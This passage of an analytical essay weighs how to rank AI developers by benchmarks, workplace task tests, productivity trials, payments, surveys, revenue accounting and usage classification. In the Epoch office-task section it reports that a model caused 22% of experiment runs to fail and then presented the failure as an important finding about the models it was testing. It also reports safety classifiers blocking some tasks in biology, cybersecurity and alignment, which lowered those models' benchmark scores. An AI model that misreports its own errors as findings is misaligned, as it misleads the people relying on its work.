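Even if all these faults were fixed, a composite index would still reduce a model's many abilities to one number, and the ranking would depend on how much weight each ability gets. If model X beats model Y by 10 points on coding but trails by 5 on everything else, Y leads by 2 points when coding gets 20% of the weight, and X leads by 1 when it gets 40%.

In September, GPT-6 Astra led overall in Lee's comparison on Epoch's index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. If coding benchmarks are a good guide to coding work, a company that chose a coding agent by overall score would have picked the wrong model.

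In the Artificial Analysis scores that OpenAI published with Astra at the start of September, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 4.5 points. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both models at 53. Neither model had changed, but Artificial Analysis had swapped in harder tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 59% to 52%. The size of that lead depends on who ran the test, since MindStudio gives the scores as 57.9% and 55.8%, a gap of 2 points instead of 7. Artificial Analysis ran all 66 tasks three times, but with so few tasks, chance alone could produce most of a 7-point gap.

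Other scoreboards also gave different results. Improvado, a marketing software company that compared the two models, noted that Fable 5.1 was first in Arena's agent ranking, though the margins of error overlapped.

Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for law, medicine, engineering and economics, but these probably rank models much as a general index would. Four general tests appear in all of them, and the economics index has only five tests in total. The legal index contains no test made up only of legal work, although Artificial Analysis runs such a test, with 120 private tasks from the legal software company Harvey.

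Kearns, in an Oxford master's thesis, frames the question as one of construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. People care whether a model can do mathematics, and a mathematics benchmark is only evidence of that. Kearns argues that many flawed tests can still give a good estimate together, because their errors tend to cancel. This gives composite indices an advantage over single benchmarks, but only when the errors are unrelated. If a developer tunes its models to every popular benchmark, the errors all inflate its scores and averaging won't remove them. Kearns also found, using results for open models, that standard methods of extracting abilities from test scores mostly recover the model's size.

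Buyers' tastes differ too. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) analyzes about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages, using Arena's usual method to rate the models. A ranking "covers" a vote if its predicted chance of a win is close enough to what the voter chose. The best single ranking covered 21% of votes, while five rankings, fitted to groups of voters by language and type of task, together covered more than 96%.

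Model rankings sometimes differed extremely between languages. Grok 4 was among the top five models overall but came last of the 52 for the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A global leaderboard could place a developer in the middle even if its models were far ahead in Arabic and far behind in English.

Moondra and colleagues report that about 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each vote for model A over model B is matched by one for B over A. This can happen even when voters have a clear preference. If they prefer A to B by 64 to 36, 72 of the 100 votes cancel. Arena also tends to match models of similar strength, which makes close results more common. The rankings for single languages may look more accurate than they are, because some groups had few votes and a ranking can fit a few votes by luck. The models also date from 2025. Still, the gap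 between 21% and 96% is large, and five rankings are few enough to be useful.

### Tests built from real work

If buyers pay for finished work, benchmarks could test models on producing it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three attempts to do this, and others have appeared since. The scores in the table are not comparable with one another because the tests use different criteria for success.

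| Test | Where the tasks come from | How people grade them | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | Experts write tasks for 44 occupations | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | 74% wins or ties, February 2026 | Brand and Burnham |
| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | Bankers, consultants and lawyers write tasks that are hard for AI | An AI model checks the answer against a list | 30%, February 2026 | Brand and Burnham |
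| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI) | Freelancers' past projects | Experts judge whether the AI's work is at least as good | 4%, February 2026 | Brand and Burnham |
| GDPx (SemiAnalysis) | 14 specialist partners supply tasks in 11 fields | Pass or fail in law and finance | 19.3%, November 2026 | Kan and colleagues |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's own staff work | The standards Epoch applies to employees | 65% of criteria, October 2026 | Hong and colleagues |

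GDPval and GDPx differ most in how their makers choose the tasks. For GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 occupations whose work is largely digital from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argue that a test of leading models should concentrate on work where extra capability is worth the most, because many jobs don't need the best model and can't justify its price. Their test leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, quantitative trading, biology and AI research.

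GDPval is the better guide to how much of the economy's office work a model could help with. GDPx's approach is reasonable for comparing developers' sales, because a small number of heavy users supply most of the leading developers' revenue. But SemiAnalysis chose GDPx's fields by its own judgement of what is valuable, and has not checked that judgement against what customers spend. One of the eleven fields is research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, which few companies outside the AI industry buy models for.

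GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9%. On 206 tasks, the gap between the first two is about six tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini is about eleven tasks, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference.

Refusals also affect the scores. Safety classifiers sometimes block Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably why another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, did best in biology. They therefore published a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI led both rankings, and they accept that either could be considered right. The first is more relevant to a biotechnology company, which has no use for a model that refuses its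 questions.

OpenAI tested models under different conditions on GDPval. It gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and tested Claude through Anthropic's website. Brand and Burnham found no details of how it tested Gemini or Grok. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, with the same harness for every model. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 rating points lower there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra may have stopped too early. It averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of Artificial Analysis' other tests, but a customer who upgraded because of its overall score might have got worse reports.

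Brand and Burnham's main criticism of all three tests they reviewed is that the model gets one set of instructions and hands in one piece of work. It can't ask what the client meant, and nobody sends the work back with comments. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model also receives exactly what it needs, whereas an office worker has to find the right file among hundreds. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to correlate with usefulness for handing over separate tasks, but not for replacing whole jobs.

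### Eleven tasks from one office

To test AI in conditions closer to a real workplace, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave it some of his own tasks in February, such as copying an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website. He judged each result by whether he would want to use it, and the AI failed every task. He estimated a 10% chance that AI would manage the whole article job, slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

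The Epoch Automation Reports extend this to more of the staff's work. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models' work on eleven office tasks by the criteria they would use for a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Astra led Fable 5.1 by three points on Epoch's index that month but not on the office tasks, though eleven tasks are too few to detect a small difference.

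The failures often came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point, whereas an Epoch designer drew a simple chart.

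Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. This may explain why a higher score can bring a buyer little extra value until it passes some threshold. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours. If checking and repairing an AI's draft takes three hours, the company saves one. If a better model cuts that to two and a half hours, the company saves an hour and a half. Once the drafts are reliable enough to use unchecked, it saves all four. The last improvement is worth far more than the earlier ones, but a score that rises steadily from 50% to 65% to 80% does not show when drafts become that reliable.

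How a test counts success also matters. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts. If each attempt had ten independent criteria, a model could get that result by meeting each one 89% of the time. Both figures would describe the same work, but a law firm would want to know how often the model gets a document completely right.

The 65% slightly understates what models can do for Epoch. Its staff removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. Removing tasks as AI learns them keeps the test difficult, but the score then covers only the remaining work. Employees may also grade strictly when the test is whether AI can do their jobs.

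In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of Epoch's index. Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher on the index than Fable 5.1 had in October, a gain that usually takes about seven months.

Mollick (2026), a Wharton School professor who used Fable 5.2 before its release, is more impressed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick adds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these gaps have become harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors. The two views are compatible, because a model can often produce expert work and still miss something in each of eleven jobs with a checklist.

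### Does the work get done faster?

A buyer could judge a tool by how much time it saves rather than by the quality of its output. METR measured time savings in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

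The models in that trial, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, so its finding that AI slowed programmers down should not be applied to current models. Programmers may continue to misjudge how much AI helps them, however. Companies often decide whether to renew a subscription by asking staff if it helps, and the programmers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by almost 40 percentage points. This is as much a problem for adoption as a measure of quality as it is for benchmarks.

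In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial. Programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI probably helps most on those tasks.

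METR concluded that it had to change the design of its trial, which needs people who will work without the tools. Fewer people will agree to this as the tools improve. Some refused even though they were being paid to take part, which is also revealed-preference evidence about the tools' quality.

These trials compare work with AI to work without it, so they don't rank AI developers. A trial that randomly assigned programmers to Claude or GPT would be more useful to a company choosing a supplier. It would have to finish within a few months, because the leading models change that often, and METR's trials took longer.

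### Price, trust, integration and support

Testers have made the most progress in measuring cost. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same price per token and the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. But Artificial Analysis also recorded each model's token use and cost per task. Astra used about a third as many output tokens and cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

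How much that matters depends on the customer. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a month would save $43,700 by choosing Astra. A lawyer who runs five a week would save about $22 a week and would gladly pay that much for a slightly better memo.

Trust is harder to measure, partly because testers usually publish averages. A model that scores 60% might always solve the same 60% of tasks, or it might solve each task 60% of the time. A buyer can give the first model only the tasks it handles well, but has to check everything the second one does. Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench task three times, which is enough to tell these two cases apart, but it reports the average.

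Benchmarks can partly measure how well a model works with the tools people use it in. Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index runs Astra inside OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 inside Anthropic's Claude Code, as a programmer would, and both scored 62 in September. No public test can include a customer's own databases, approval rules and half-finished projects. Companies can help fill this gap by testing models on their own documents, as Candelon and colleagues advise, but nobody outside the company can see the results.

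Buyers' preferences depend partly on how pleasant a model is to use. Kan and colleagues rank OpenAI's models first but describe them as extremely unpleasant to work with, and think this is why people on social media prefer Gemini 4 Neon. They treat such opinions as a distraction from the models' real ability. But an employer whose staff will use the model all day is paying for pleasantness too, since staff who dislike a tool may stop using it.

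None of these tests measures support. A bank may care how fast a supplier responds to a breakdown, who pays if an error costs a client money, and how much warning it gets before a developer withdraws a model it has spent months approving. An extra year of access to the approved version could be worth more to the bank than several points on a benchmark index.

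## What user, payment and revenue figures count

Buyers consider support, trust and ease of use when they choose a model, so their purchases reflect qualities that benchmarks don't measure. But every source of adoption figures leaves out some buyers, and which developer ranks first can depend on whether the source counts customers, tokens or money.

### Three developers and ten customers

Suppose ten companies buy AI models from three developers. Developer A sells a mid-priced model for office work, B sells a cheap one for processing large numbers of documents, and C sells an expensive one for difficult programming. Eight companies pay A, five pay B and two pay C. Half the companies pay two developers, so the customer shares add up to 150%.

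| Invented monthly figures | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tokens | 100 million | 700 million | 200 million |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $1 | $9 |
| Spending | $500 | $700 | $1,800 |
| Customer share | **80%** | 50% | 20% |
| Usage share | 10% | **70%** | 20% |
| Spend share | 17% | 23% | **60%** |

Each of the three could truthfully advertise itself as the market leader. C may be able to charge $9 because its model is the best, but the figures would look the same if its two customers were bound by long contracts.

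C's lead is also fragile. If one of its customers moved 100 million tokens of work to A at A's price, A would take in $1,000 of the $2,600 that the ten companies would then spend, and would lead in spending as well as customers. C's share of spending would drop from 60% to 35%, while its share of customers would drop only from 20% to 10%.

### Counting payments

Ramp's index is the best-known count of customers. It uses card and bill payments by Ramp's business customers, more than 85,000 of them in the United States. Benaich explains that a business counts as an adopter in a given month if it paid for any AI product or service. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it benefits when businesses worry about their AI bills, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic or OpenAI.

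Unlike surveys, payment records don't depend on anyone's memory, but the company receiving the money may not be the one that built the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Such cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*). Ramp's customer counts probably miss businesses that buy Claude only through Amazon or OpenAI's models only through Microsoft, because those businesses pay the reseller. Both developers therefore probably have more customers than Ramp records, but the index doesn't show which of them it undercounts more.

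Ramp's customers are also probably much keener on AI than the average business. In September, 55.9% of them paid for AI, while the US Census Bureau's representative survey found that 19.8% of businesses used it in the two weeks to 3 May 2026. (The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so older results are not comparable.) Some of the gap comes from four months of growth and from Ramp's longer measurement window. But the Bureau also counts firms that use only free tools, which should narrow the gap.

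Even careful organisations generalise from one company's customers to all businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cites Ramp's index for the claim that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September, but this is true only of Ramp's customers.

A skewed sample can also put the wrong developer first. The St. Louis Fed's economists note that industry affects adoption much more than company size does, with the information sector (including software and publishing) at the top and finance just behind. As an invented example, suppose half the businesses in a sample are technology firms, of which 80% pay developer A and 64% pay developer B. Of the rest, 10% pay A and 16% pay B. In that sample A leads by 45% to 40%. If only 5% of the country's businesses are technology firms, B leads nationally by 18%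 to 14%. There is no evidence that Anthropic's lead on Ramp would reverse in this way, but the Census estimate cannot rule it out because it covers AI of every kind and does not rank developers.

The skew matters less for tracking where the money goes. Kharazian describes the heaviest spenders as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A sample with too many of these firms represents American business poorly, but it is fairly useful for studying Anthropic's and OpenAI's best customers.

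### Asking buyers

Surveys can cover purchases that no payments company handles, but their results depend on who answers and what they remember. Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 decision-makers at US businesses for its *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) and combined their answers with its own model of the market. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* gives the number as 495 IT decision-makers, who answered between 7 and 25 November 2025. Respondents decided for themselves which items in their 2025 budgets counted as generative AI, so two companies with the same bills could have reported different totals.

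Menlo's November 2026 percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI cover only APIs, which are part of what businesses buy. Menlo counts finished applications as a separate $77.3 billion market, which includes $25 billion for chatbots and $24 billion for the AI developers' own coding agents. A developer could therefore be well behind in APIs and well ahead in chatbots.

Menlo published the report eight days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and fifteen days before Anthropic set the share price. Menlo's website now congratulates Anthropic on the sale in a message signed "From your partners at Menlo Ventures". Menlo stood to gain if investors thought Anthropic was winning, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

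A survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, the reverse of Menlo's ranking. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), published in January, reports the responses of 100 senior executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies. OpenAI's models were in production use at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models. Menlo's estimate for 2025, made a few months earlier, gave Anthropic 40% of API spending and OpenAI 27%.

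Each investor found that the company it had invested in was ahead. Bias is one possible reason, but the surveys also covered different buyers, so the results could have differed even if both firms counted honestly. Wang and colleagues left out AI start-ups, including the makers of coding tools, and warned that shares among start-ups might look very different. Coding start-ups buy a lot of tokens and Anthropic is strong in programming, so leaving them out could have lowered Anthropic's share.

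Wang and colleagues also disclosed that their sample of executives was not random. An outside company picked them from its database, and all of them worked at organisations already using AI, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts. As a cross-check, they cited the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, where OpenAI's customer share was around 85% and Anthropic's near 55%. That supports their count of customers, but not their estimate of how those customers divided their spending. Their most convincing finding may be that Anthropic had gained more customers than any other leading developer since May 2025, because it did not favour their own investment.

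Even a survey of 100 companies can detect large gaps. If the companies were chosen at random, a result of 78% would have a margin of error of about eight points and a result of 44% about ten, so chance could not explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. The survey's age is a bigger problem than its size. By November 2026 it was ten months old, and the executives had been using GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they were surveyed.

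### Google comes first and third

Google's position varies even more. Menlo estimates that it receives 9% of enterprise API spending, far behind Anthropic and OpenAI. But Google leads in the *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), for which the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 102 people in September. They worked at organisations with at least 100 employees, or as consultants to them. Among those with AI in production, 68% used Google Cloud, Google's Gemini models or both, and 41% used OpenAI.

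The two results are compatible because VentureBeat counted organisations, while Menlo measured shares of spending. Even if all of the 68% used Gemini, they might not spend much on it. For example, if 68 of 100 companies each spend $1,000 a month on Gemini, and all 100 together spend $755,000 a month on model APIs, Google has 68% of the companies as customers but receives 9% of the spending.

VentureBeat's figure also includes companies that use Google Cloud but not Gemini. Google Cloud rents out computers for almost any use and resells Claude, so a company that uses Claude through Google Cloud adds to Google's 68%. Menlo would presumably count that company's API spending as Anthropic's.

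The 68% is therefore a reasonable measure of Google's reach as a supplier of AI infrastructure, which was the subject of the survey, but weak evidence about demand for Google's models. Menlo's 9%, however, probably understates Google's position, because Google also earns money when customers run other developers' models on its computers.

Surveys of plans rank the companies differently again. VentureBeat asked organisations that intended to adopt a new computing platform within a year which ones they were considering. Google Cloud and Oracle's cloud each got 31%, OpenAI 29%, Gemini 26% and Anthropic 10%. Anthropic's low figure may only mean that respondents do not think of it as a computing platform.

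The table sets out who each source covers and who stands behind it.

| Source | Who it covers | What it counts | Latest result | Owner's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp index (Kharazian) | More than 85,000 US businesses that use Ramp | Any payment in the month | October 2026: Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | Sells spending-control software |
| Menlo Ventures | US businesses; about 500 decision-makers in the 2025 edition | Share of API spending | November 2026: Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Invests in Anthropic and OpenRouter |
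| Andreessen Horowitz (Wang and colleagues) | 100 executives at very large companies | Models in production use | January 2026: OpenAI 78%, Anthropic 44% | Invests in OpenAI |
| VentureBeat | 102 people at, or advising, organisations with 100 or more staff | Platforms in production use | September 2026: Google 68%, OpenAI 41% | Sells events and advertising to the industry |
| US Census Bureau (Benaich) | Representative sample of US businesses | Any AI use in two weeks | May 2026: 19.8%, all developers together | None among developers |

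OpenAI's customer share is about 41% according to Ramp and VentureBeat, 78% according to Andreessen Horowitz and 85% according to Yipit. The figures cover such different dates and company sizes that they could all be correct.

### A few buyers supply most of the money

On Ramp, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue. If 1,000 businesses with that split paid OpenAI and Anthropic a total of $100,000 a month, ten would pay an average of $8,000 each and the other 990 would pay an average of about $20.

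If one of the ten moves all its work from OpenAI to Anthropic, each company's spend share changes by eight percentage points, but its customer share changes by only a tenth of a point. If instead 100 of the small businesses start paying Anthropic $20 a month, Anthropic's customer share rises by ten points, but total spending rises by only 2%. Customer share and spend share can therefore move separately, or in opposite directions.

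The ratio between heavy and typical business spending on AI stayed almost the same from July to October. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) gives Ramp's figures for July, when the top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee and the median business spent $11.95, a ratio of about 620 to 1. By October both amounts had risen by more than a third.

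Token shares and spending shares also differ within a single developer's range. A month after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model made up 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's businesses bought and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. A Fable 5 token therefore cost them about twice as much as an average token from Anthropic's other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost half as much as Fable 5, made up 25% of the OpenAI tokens they bought and 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models.

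PYMNTS also reports that Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much money as Sol, which allows a comparison of the two developers' total sales. For every $100 that Ramp's businesses spent on OpenAI's models, they spent $23 on Sol and so about $17 on Fable 5. If that $17 was 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, the total was about $150. Anthropic therefore led by about 50% in money, but by only about 10% in customers in October. Menlo, an Anthropic investor, also puts Anthropic ahead in its API estimate, and Ramp's payment records give that ranking some independent support.

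Anthropic's draft share prospectus shows how much the company depends on large buyers. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, according to a Reuters report relayed by 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor, a coding tool, and GitHub Copilot. If the guess is right, Anthropic's largest customers were companies that also offer models from OpenAI and Google, and could send work elsewhere without cancelling anything.

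By September 2026 the company had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 of them had each paid at least $1 million over the year, and about 250 had paid at least $10 million.

Most of the growth seems to have come from customers who were already paying. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure usually compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, so those customers were paying roughly nine times as much. If the rate applied to the whole business, they would account for about $12.4 billion of Anthropic's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue. A customer count would not have shown nearly all of the increase in their spending.

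### What developers report about themselves

Developers publish three main kinds of figure: users, revenue over a past period, and revenue projected over a year.

User counts depend heavily on the time window. If 100 million people each open a chatbot on one random day a month, it has 100 million monthly users but about 23 million weekly users. A developer can honestly quote either number. Neither measures how long people used the chatbot, and a person with two accounts may count twice.

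Revenue in a share filing is much more reliable, because a company that misstates it can face lawsuits and action from regulators. Anthropic had a strong reason to look successful, since it was about to sell about $81 billion of shares (980 million at $83 each, priced on 18 November) (Anthropic, 2026). But it also had to disclose unflattering facts, such as an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

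The first version of the filing, on 26 October, gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple, 86 times the figure for the last quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, First Read* that this was about $16.9 billion. A week later Anthropic filed an amended version with the exact figure, $16,956 million, up from $1,382 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The quarterly accounts had not yet been audited.

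Annualised revenue projects a company's recent sales over a full year, so $4 billion in one month becomes $48 billion. For a fast-growing company, this is much more than it has earned. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, but the company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The projection makes most sense for subscriptions, which customers tend to renew. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, less than three months' sales at its second-quarter pace. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum over several years.

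OpenAI's reported revenue depends heavily on the accounting method. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that its annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. The higher number was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's accounting method, so the difference did not reflect a collapse in sales.

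Anthropic and OpenAI treat sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic books them gross, so if a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists Amazon's cut as an expense. OpenAI books some partner sales net, recording only its own share, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts at about 20 cents of each dollar.

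Accounting rules allow both methods. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale and which is the agent. The principal controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud companies as its sales channel. For sales through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal.

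If OpenAI's share of every sale it books net is 20%, the missing $20 billion is the other 80%. Customers would then be spending about $25 billion a year on OpenAI's models through partners, of which OpenAI records $5 billion.

Anthropic's net revenue can also be roughly estimated. According to Futurum Group, the company counts the cloud providers' cut as a sales and marketing expense. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year, so the cut was at most that much. Net revenue would therefore be at least $13.1 billion, or about 80% of the $16.3 billion in gross revenue. The same share of the third-quarter figure would be about $55 billion a year.

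| Annualised revenue, late 2026 | Anthropic (third quarter × 4) | OpenAI (end of September) |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's usual method | $68 billion | $50 billion |
| Both gross | $68 billion | nearly $70 billion |
| Both net of partners' share | at least $55 billion | $50 billion |

Anthropic appears to be 36% ahead when each company's revenue is counted by its usual method. The two are about level when both are counted gross, and Anthropic leads by at least 9% when both are counted net. The dates still favour OpenAI slightly, because Anthropic's figure is an average for the whole quarter and its sales were growing. If its sales grew by the same percentage every month, its September revenue would annualise to about $77 billion. But growth was slowing, as Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

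Gross revenue is the better measure of what customers are willing to spend, and net revenue is closer to what a developer has left for chips and research. Neither separates business customers from consumers, so neither shows a developer's success with business buyers, which Menlo and Ramp try to measure.

OpenAI's latest annualized revenue figure is also about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that this was unchanged from two months earlier and that quarterly performance was almost 20% below the company's projections.

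Reported revenue also helps to interpret outside estimates. Menlo Ventures puts business spending on AI at $177 billion "by September 2026" and attributes 69% of it, or about $122 billion, to the leading developers. Those developers cannot have earned that much from businesses in nine months. Anthropic took in $33 billion, and even at $70 billion a year OpenAI would have taken in no more than about $53 billion. Menlo's total is therefore probably an annual pace, not the amount businesses had already spent. Comparing it with a developer's revenue for the year so far would badly underestimate that developer's share.

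### Use that leaves no trace

Payment records leave out free use, such as when a company's staff all rely on the free version of Gemini. Free users can still matter to a developer's position, since some will pay later and others will ask their employers for the tool they know.

Bundling also hides use. When a business buys office software that includes an AI assistant, the software company sends one bill, and neither that bill nor Ramp's record of it shows which developer's model the assistant uses. Such purchases are common among large companies. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of the executives in their sample preferred to buy AI from established suppliers when they could, and that Microsoft 365 Copilot was the most widely used chat assistant in the sample. A developer whose models run inside Copilot may have millions of users who would not name that developer in a survey.

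Bundles and bulk subscriptions can also make adoption look higher than it is. If a company buys 1,000 subscriptions at $30 a month and only 200 employees ever log in, the developer still reports $30,000 of monthly revenue, and a payments index still counts the company as an active customer. When the contract comes up for renewal, the company will probably notice that it is paying $150 a month for each person who uses the product.

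These figures also cover only some countries. The Ramp, Menlo and Census figures cover American businesses, and the executives Andreessen Horowitz surveyed worked in North America, Europe, Australia and parts of Asia. Alibaba and other Chinese developers have many customers in China whom none of the American sources count, so their low shares in these figures are not evidence of low sales.

Use of self-hosted models is the hardest to count. A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers pays for chips and electricity but sends the model's developer nothing, and no marketplace records the tokens. Menlo estimates that open-source models' share of enterprise usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but estimates like this depend partly on what companies know about their own systems. In VentureBeat's survey, 27% of the organisations that answered could not say with confidence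 which of their models were open-weight. Most of those running open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory.

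## What usage by task shows

Ramp can record that a company paid for Claude, but not whether its staff used it to fix software or write birthday messages. If programmers who can choose any model keep paying a high price to use one for their hardest bugs, that is evidence both that the model is good and that people will buy it. This is the argument for treating what people use a model for as the best guide to which developer is ahead. The argument is stronger for some tasks than others, since Zhang and colleagues found that a better score increases sales far more in programming than in trivia.

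People do not always use AI most for the work that matters most to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of them, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on it. Surveyed scientists thought that generating ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. Heavy use for a task may mean that the model does it well, or only that people would rather not do it themselves.

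### How a program labels a conversation

Programs sort the conversations because there are too many for people to read and the companies promise their users privacy. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. One program removed personal details, then a small OpenAI model put each message into one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. They also gave the model up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. The model's labels mostly agreed with people's on a public set of conversations.

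In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, but their breakdown by task is based on the roughly 0.25% of prompts and responses that OpenRouter labels. These come from customers who share their data in return for lower prices. A Google classifier processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returns a category with a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investor Andreessen Horowitz, dropped labels with a confidence below 0.5 and merged the rest into broad groups such as programming, translation and role-play.

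The classifier processes only the first thousand characters of a request, or roughly 250 tokens. Programming requests on OpenRouter routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, so it processes about 1% of such a request. If a coding tool starts every request with the same standing instructions, a request to draft a letter may be classified as programming. The category names can also mislead. About 80% of "science" use is about machine learning and AI, and "role-play" includes adult content.

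Random mistakes also distort comparisons. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of programming messages and wrongly labels 2% of everything else as programming. If 4% of a developer's messages are about programming, the measured share is 5.5%, and if 60% are, it is 55%. The mistakes inflate small shares and shrink large ones, which makes developers look more alike than they are.

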